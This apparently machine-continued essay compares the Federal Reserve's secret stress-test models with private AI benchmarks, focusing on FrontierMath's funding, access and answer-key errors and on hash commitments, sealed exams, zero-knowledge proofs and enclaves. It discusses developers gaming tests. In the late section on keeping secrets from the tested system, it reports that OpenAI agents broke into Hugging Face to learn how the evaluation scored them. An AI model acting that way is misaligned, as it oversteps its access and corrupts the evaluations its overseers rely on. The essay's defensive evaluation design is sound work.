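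Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that confidential models prevent independent checks of their accuracy, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources. Banks can appeal, which lets the Fed correct some mistakes, but a bank has to suspect a mistake first. In September 2025 the Fed agreed to recalculate Morgan Stanley's buffer at the bank's request, and its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) links two adjustments in its models to that decision.

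These corrections are likely to be lopsided because a bank has strong reason to report an error that raises its capital requirement and little reason to report one that lowers it. Academics and investors can balance this only if they take part, and the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records just five comments.

Federal agencies in the United States generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule binds anyone. Since 2020, the Federal Reserve has used each bank's test result directly in setting its capital requirement. The banks' legal argument is that models with this effect work like binding rules, so the public should be able to see and challenge them first. On this view, even a perfectly accurate secret formula would be unfair, because a bank could not know what the law required of it or contest the calculation.

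Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the plan to average results. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said, according to Banking Dive. Banks can't know in advance which loans will fail in a real recession, so a bank that can prepare precisely for the test may be less ready for a recession. This is a good argument for unpredictable scenarios but a weaker one for secret models, because a bank can prepare for many possible recessions but can do little about an unknown error in the Fed's calculations.

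### From the lawsuit to the final rules

On 23 December 2024 the Fed said it would propose disclosing its models and inviting comments on them. Trade groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued the same month, seeking more transparency and a say in how the Fed makes the rules. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports.

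In September 2025, Michael Barr, another Fed governor, suggested instead that the test stop setting binding requirements. The Fed would raise the fixed minimum and leave supervisors to deal with risks specific to one bank. It could then change its models quickly without changing anyone's legal obligations. This would weaken both the legal objection and banks' reason for gaming the test, because the result would no longer be a direct target. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, replied that Barr's approach was inconsistent with the law and with commitments the Fed had made to a federal court.

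In October 2025 the Fed voted 6–1, with Barr opposed, to seek comments on its plan to disclose its stress test models. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) set out the proposed rule and directed readers to the models' full documentation. According to Aiken and colleagues, the documentation would generally include each model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and the alternatives the Fed had considered. The Fed would update the documentation every year, and would ask for comments on each year's scenario and on any "material" change to a model before using it.

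The first effect was a delay. The 2026 test largely reused the previous year's models because the new ones were still out for comment. In February 2026 the Fed voted to keep every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027. Bowman said waiting would let the Fed correct any deficiencies the public found. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented again, arguing that the comment process was making the tests "stagnate" and had frozen the buffers at outdated levels. The delay fits that warning, though one transition year is not enough to show whether delays will recur. The freeze may not have lowered requirements overall, since the average projected fall in capital was slightly smaller in 2026 than in 2025.

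The Fed approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) describes the final rules as largely the same as the proposals. Two of the final provisions came from public comment, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

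As of December 2026, the rules are final, but most of their effects on banks are still to come. The Fed plans to calculate new buffers in 2027. It will start averaging results in 2028, so that the averages include only results from models the public could comment on. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. It has opened a separate 60-day consultation on a better model of banks' non-interest income.

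### Gaming and the Fed's safeguards

The Federal Reserve (2019) had already acknowledged the drawbacks of "full transparency" and said it had tried to reveal more while keeping the test dynamic and effective. Aiken and colleagues name two drawbacks of the 2025 plan. One is the monoculture. The other is that the Fed might be slow to change a model while banks build up risks that the model understates, which is close to what Tarullo feared. They weigh these against public accountability, better models, easier planning for banks and more information for investors.

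The proposal partly limits the second drawback by defining which changes are material. The Fed must collect comments before making a change that would move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or move all the banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1. It can make smaller changes immediately. But closing a loophole that is worth a lot to banks would probably require a material change. For the bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, the 0.2-point threshold is worth $2 billion of capital. Banks could keep using a loophole of that size while the Fed collected comments on how to fix it.

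Timing offers better protection. The proposal moves the date of the balance sheets used in the test from 31 December to 30 September, and the Fed expects to publish each draft scenario around 15 October. Aiken and colleagues present the earlier date as a way to allow time for comments, but it also prevents a bank from rearranging the tested balance sheet after reading the scenario. The bank can still prepare for the models, which it will have seen long before.

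Under the final rules, banks with large trading businesses face two market shocks each year, and only the larger loss counts. A bank that arranges its trades to do well in one shock gains nothing if it does badly in the other. This is like testing an AI model on two tasks and counting only the lower score.

The freeze was a temporary safeguard, because a bank gains little from gaming a result that will not change its requirement. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, a Fed governor said in February 2026 that publishing scenarios early could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, but that holding the buffers unchanged limited the risk for that year.

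The Fed's partial disclosure in 2019 could help show how much banks would game a published model. If banks responded to it, those in the test should have shifted more than banks too small for the test towards loans on which the Fed's illustrations showed low losses. That shift alone would not prove gaming, because a bank that moves into loans that really are safer is doing what the test intends. A researcher would also have to show that the loans later lost more than the Fed's models had predicted.

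Leitner and Williams cite less direct evidence, which concerns the drawbacks of secrecy. In a 2016 study, Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino found signs that uncertainty about new mortgage rules led banks to lend less. This makes it plausible that a secret stress test has the same effect, although those banks were waiting for regulators to write a rule, while banks facing a secret test have to guess at one already in use. Leitner and Williams also mention studies in which stress tests affected how much banks lent and to whom, but say that these do not examine the effect of regulatory uncertainty.

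### What carries over to AI benchmarks

The Fed can publish its models more safely than most evaluators can publish an answer key, because it can see how banks respond. Banks regularly send it detailed data on their holdings, and the 2025 proposal would add data to help the models capture risk. If many banks moved into an asset whose risk the models understate, supervisors could see it. A benchmark's evaluator usually sees only a model's answers, not the data its developer trained it on. Gaming is also more expensive for a bank than for a developer, because the bank has to buy the riskier assets and bear their losses.

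Consulting on every important change would work poorly for AI benchmarks. Banks change their portfolios gradually, and the Fed tests them once a year. AI developers release new models every few months, so an evaluator that had to wait for comments could publish several rounds of inflated scores before fixing an exploited item.

The legal argument applies only partly to AI leaderboards, because developers usually choose to enter them and organisers can generally change the scoring without asking. But the fairness argument becomes stronger as the consequences become more serious. If a regulator used a secret benchmark to decide which AI systems a company could sell, the company could reasonably make the same complaint as the banks, and in some countries it might have similar legal rights. The EU's plan to use benchmarks in judging which models pose systemic risks is a step in that direction.

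Evaluators could voluntarily adopt an appeals process like the Fed's. A developer that suspected errors in the answer key could ask the evaluator to check particular items, and the evaluator could publish the outcome without revealing the questions. To counter the bias towards corrections that raise scores, the evaluator could also have an independent expert check a random sample of the items that models got right.

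## FrontierMath: who holds the secret and how others can check

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, is secret from every AI developer except OpenAI, which funded it. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, kept its models secret from every bank.

FrontierMath consists of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. The answer is often a whole number, and a computer grades it. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch published 12 of the 350 as examples and kept the rest private.

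### What OpenAI could see

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems in the main set and owns them. Epoch can test any model on them and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, such as a rival developer or an outside auditor.

The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before revealing its involvement. Epoch asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI gave permission only in time for the announcement of its o3 model that December. In *bruce's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce points out that the version of the FrontierMath paper dated 20 December acknowledges OpenAI's support. Epoch did not explain until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.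 Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying, although Epoch says the contract would have allowed it to tell them.

OpenAI itself ran FrontierMath on o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the result accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model". Epoch's own results later differed from OpenAI's, possibly because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch could not tell which reason applied because it took no part in OpenAI's runs.

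Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that a binding written promise would at least increase the legal risk to OpenAI if a whistleblower showed that it had broken the promise. Even under a promise not to train, a developer with the problems and solutions can score as many versions of a model as it likes and release the best, and nobody outside sees the other scores. Epoch's account does not suggest that OpenAI did this, but OpenAI's rivals could not have done it, whereas on Chatbot Arena some companies merely had more private tests than others.

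Epoch AI promised to disclose funding and access from the outset in future. When xAI paid it to test Grok 4, Epoch reported the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement.

### Scores on the held-out problems

As a remedy, Epoch AI created a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It later withheld 20 of the Tier 4 problems from OpenAI completely. Two of its newsletters, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, compare how OpenAI's models performed on the problems OpenAI had access to and on the ones withheld from it.

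| Private problems | What Epoch gave OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 237 in Tiers 1–3 | Problems and solutions | Not reported | 52% |
| 53 in Tiers 1–3 | Problems only | Not reported | 42% |
| 28 in Tier 4 | Problems and solutions | 18% | 25% |
| 20 in Tier 4 | Neither | 50% | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others. The 95% margin of error is about 15 points, so the result is compatible with no advantage or with one of 25 points. In Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro both did much better on the problems OpenAI had never received. For GPT-5.2 Pro, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, which suggests that the withheld problems were easier.

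If the problems withheld from OpenAI were easier than the shared ones, they cannot show that access gave no advantage, because the difference in difficulty could have hidden one. Epoch could correct for this by comparing OpenAI's models with those of companies that had seen none of the problems. If Anthropic's and Google's models showed the same gaps between the two sets, difficulty would explain them. If only OpenAI's models did better than expected on the shared problems, that would suggest access had helped.

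### Errors in 42% of the problems

In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, each worth about two percentage points. The grading program for one had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The other had a mistake in its wording, so Epoch corrected it and retested every model that had scored over 10%. Epoch also found an error in one of the public examples. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but the key gave a different answer.

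These were a small part of the problem. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

Every model's score rose, though the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Models probably could not have scored that high on the old version, which had 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3. If a correct solver would have missed all of them, the highest honest score was about 57%. This figure is rough because a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a badly worded problem, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was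 much closer to the maximum than it seemed at the time.

Outsiders could read only 12 problems, so they had little chance of finding these mistakes. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the others and could have learned which of its models' failures were really errors in the answer key, while a rival could see only that its score was low.

The wrong answers could still be evidence of leakage. A model trained on the old solutions would tend to reproduce Epoch's mistakes, much as a model trained on a DyePack file reproduces its planted answers. Epoch could check the answers it has stored to see whether OpenAI's models matched the incorrect keys more often than equally able models from other companies did, although a model could naturally make some of the same mistakes independently.

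### Private content and public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. Content means the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for combining the results. Design means the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that its scores reflect that ability.

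They compare five tests, including the SAT, an American college admissions exam; NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which compares commercial systems; and SEAL, a group of private leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI.

| Test | What is hidden | What is public | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Live questions | Specifications, reasons for them, studies comparing scores with college grades | Methods that work for human candidates may be too lax for AI |
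| NIST's face test | Test images, often even after the test | Protocols, error rates, reports on demographic bias | Limited detail about the tasks |
| SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad task categories and general method | Scale AI also sells training data to developers |
| HELM | Almost nothing, apart from some medical items | 42 scenarios, seven metrics, prompts, outputs and scoring code | Models can train on the test |
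| Chatbot Arena | New prompts, until visitors type them | Voting rules, rating method and much of the data | Developers can tune to the rating method, and access is unequal |

Truong and colleagues regard the SAT as the best precedent. Colleges hold their own records of students' grades, so they can check whether SAT scores predict them without seeing the questions. Comparing an AI benchmark's scores with how well models do at real work could provide similar evidence. But an AI benchmark's questions are harder to keep secret, because a person forgets most of an exam while a commercial model's developer receives the full text of every question.

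Epoch published its method for FrontierMath, its instructions to models and its code, but kept the problems private, which is close to what Truong and colleagues recommend. Outsiders could not use the published material to find wrong answers in the key. The proposal by Truong and colleagues would have helped more with the funding dispute, since they also want evaluators to disclose who defines a benchmark and chooses its parts.

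The proposal is also unclear about scoring. Truong and colleagues list thresholds and how results are combined among the things to hide, and they criticise Chatbot Arena for having a fixed public rating method. But they also say that the public design should explain scoring criteria and how scores are derived, which an evaluator cannot fully do while hiding those details.

A hidden threshold can decide which model wins. Suppose experts mark each answer out of 10, and the benchmark counts an answer as correct if its mark reaches a secret threshold. One model gets 7 for every answer, while another gets 9 for half its answers and 4 for the rest. With a threshold of 7, the first model scores 100% and the second 50%. With a threshold of 8, the first scores zero and the second still scores 50%. An evaluator who chose the threshold after seeing the marks could pick the winner without contradicting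 the public design.

### Committing to secret weights

A commitment prevents that kind of late change. Suppose a benchmark combines scores for coding, mathematics and writing, and the evaluator wants to hide the weights until developers have submitted their models.

1. The evaluator chooses the weights, say 50%, 30% and 20%, and draws a random 128-bit salt.
2. It writes the weights and the salt in a fixed format, computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole text and publishes the hash.
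3. Developers submit their models, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The evaluator publishes the weights, the salt and each model's three scores.
5. Anyone can compute the hash again, compare it with the published one and recalculate the totals.

To change the weights undetected after publishing the hash, the evaluator would have to find different weights and a salt that produce the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. The fixed format prevents the evaluator from disputing where the weights end and the salt begins.

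The salt stops developers from guessing the weights. If the weights are whole percentages that add up to 100%, there are only 5,151 combinations. Without a salt, a developer could hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the match. A 128-bit salt makes that search infeasible. The evaluator needs a new salt for each round because the old one becomes public when the round ends.

The evaluator must also be careful about what it publishes before the reveal. Three weights that add up to 100% leave only two unknowns, so a developer who saw the separate scores and exact totals of two models could usually solve for the secret weights without breaking the hash.

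A commitment proves that the evaluator did not change the weights after publishing the hash. The evaluator could still have chosen them to suit a favoured company, or somebody could have told a developer what they were, and the hash would not reveal either. An evaluator could also publish several hashes and later open only the most convenient one, so the rules should allow one hash per round and treat a refusal to open it as a failed test. Drawing the weights by public lottery after entries close avoids these problems, because there is then no secret to choose unfairly or leak.

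*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain, a shared public record that is hard to alter later. In a pilot study, AI models judging answers changed some of their scores after learning information that the researchers had at first concealed, so the proposal keeps the judging blind until the reveal. The blockchain can establish when the evaluator made a commitment, but it adds no evidence about the quality of the test.

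### A sealed exam with later release

Revealing the weights does not let anyone check the questions. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an occasional exam in which everything becomes public after a single use, as happens with the problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including limits on time and tools, and invite anyone to propose tasks.
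2. A small committee selects the tasks, seals them in an encrypted archive and publishes the archive's hash.
3. Developers submit one frozen version of each model, without knowing even what types of task to expect.
4. The organisers run every model with the same software and publish the scores.
5. They release the tasks, the scoring code and the software so that others can repeat the test.

The hash lets the public check that nobody altered the archive. The organisers should also commit to the encryption key, because some common encryption methods allow a specially built file to open as two different documents under two keys.

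Later release matters because correcting a test can change which model did best. Cruz and Aji cite a cleaned version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. FrontierMath's corrections left the rankings similar, but an evaluator cannot know in advance whether corrections will change the rankings.

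Freezing the submissions prevents developers from tuning to scores on the sealed tasks. They can still build many versions privately and enter the one that does best on their own tests, but they cannot pick a version because it got lucky on questions nobody has seen. If the organisers find a scoring bug, they have to disclose it, fix it and retest every model.

The arrangement is weaker for commercial models, because companies that keep their models' parameters private would give the organisers access through an online service and promise not to change the version. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating some questions to detect changes, but acknowledge that this cannot reveal whether the service secretly passes questions to another system. They would therefore list these results separately from those of models that the organisers run themselves.

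The exam is also expensive, because each task can be used as a secret only once. Epoch could hardly release several hundred FrontierMath problems after every round, because they cost so much to write. It could release a random tenth each year, which would let outsiders estimate the error rate while most of the test stayed hidden. Nobody has yet run the exam as Cruz and Aji describe it. A small set of tasks might also favour whichever abilities the committee chose.

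### Proofs that hide the answer

The most developed kind of zero-knowledge proof, the zk-SNARK, can be only about 128 bytes long and quick for anyone to check, according to *PAC to the Future* (2026).

In P4Bench, Zhao and colleagues publish the problems and let developers prove that their models' answers are correct without revealing them. One type of problem is the discrete logarithm. A small example is to find which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is the fourth, because 3⁴ is 81, which is 13 more than 68 (4 × 17). With very large numbers, the answer is hard to find but still easy to check. In the other type, the model must find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula.

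A developer runs the check on its answer and produces a proof that the check succeeded. The public can verify the proof, so nobody has to trust an evaluator to grade the answer. Other developers cannot train on the answer because the developer never publishes it. Hashmarks also publish questions without answers, but anyone can test guesses against the hash of the true answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the tasks separated stronger models from weaker ones, and that making and checking the proofs was practical.

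The method needs problems whose answers a program can check without knowing them in advance. For many FrontierMath problems, Epoch's program instead compares the answer with a stored one that took a mathematician hours to derive. A proof that a developer has a correct answer also does not show that its language model found it, because the developer could have used a specialised solver or asked an expert. For a leaderboard, somebody would still have to observe the model or obtain a proof of how it produced the answer, and that proof would take far more computation.

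### Auditing a private split

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents treat people differently by race and gender when they screen job applicants, assess loans or prioritise patients. The benchmark has a public set of invented profiles and a private one. For the private set, the researchers publish its size and composition, the rules they used to build it, a shortened hash of every item and a hash of the whole file.

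Morla and colleagues say that this lets a third party confirm, without seeing an item, that the private set existed before any entry was scored, has the composition they claim and has not changed since. The hashes support the claims about timing and changes if someone eventually gets the file and can compare it with them. They do not establish the composition, because the hash of a file with 90% hiring profiles looks just as random as the hash of a file with equal numbers from each field. To check the composition, somebody has to open the file and count.

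If the published rules allow only a few million profiles, each item's hash also needs its own secret salt. Otherwise, an outsider could hash every possible profile and look for matches.

Morla and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes don't measure the quality of the items. They asked one practitioner in each of the three fields to review every profile, and the reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. The leaderboard separates scores that the maintainers have confirmed on the private set from those that developers calculated themselves. When the paper appeared, the maintainers had not yet confirmed any scores, including the researchers' own.

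*TRUCE* (2024) describes how an independent audit could cover the content too. The evaluator gives auditors the test and publishes a commitment to it. The auditors read the questions and report on their quality. During the evaluation, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the test is the one the auditors approved. Outsiders therefore don't have to trust the evaluator to use the same test, though they do have to trust the auditors' judgement.

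Even a small audit would probably have exposed the errors in FrontierMath. If 42% of the problems are faulty and experts check 10 at random, the chance that all 10 are sound is 0.58^10, or about 0.4%. The experts would need to recognise the mistakes, which could take days for each of the hardest problems. They would also need permission to read the problems from OpenAI, which owns them.

### Keeping the secret from the tested system

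Any of these arrangements can fail if the tested system or its developer obtains the secret during the evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Keeping the scoring secrets on a separate machine guards against this.

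The questions are harder to protect, because the model has to read them. After technical trouble with its usual method, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by typing problems into the ChatGPT website, so even the 20 problems it had withheld from OpenAI passed through OpenAI's servers. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2, whose parameters are public, on another company's servers to protect the problems. That service failed so often that Epoch scored only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the result less precise.

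*Double Blind Evals* (2026) argues that contracts and promises not to store questions may not prevent accidental leaks into later training. It proposes using a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose hardware shields its contents even from the machine's owner. The developer sends the enclave the model's parameters and the evaluator sends it the questions, both encrypted, so neither side sees the other's data. The evaluator writes and tests its code on a mock version beforehand. Both sides have to trust the hardware and confirm that the program inside releases only the agreed results. An enclave would also make TRUCE's zero-knowledge proof unnecessary, because the program could check the test against the commitment before running it.
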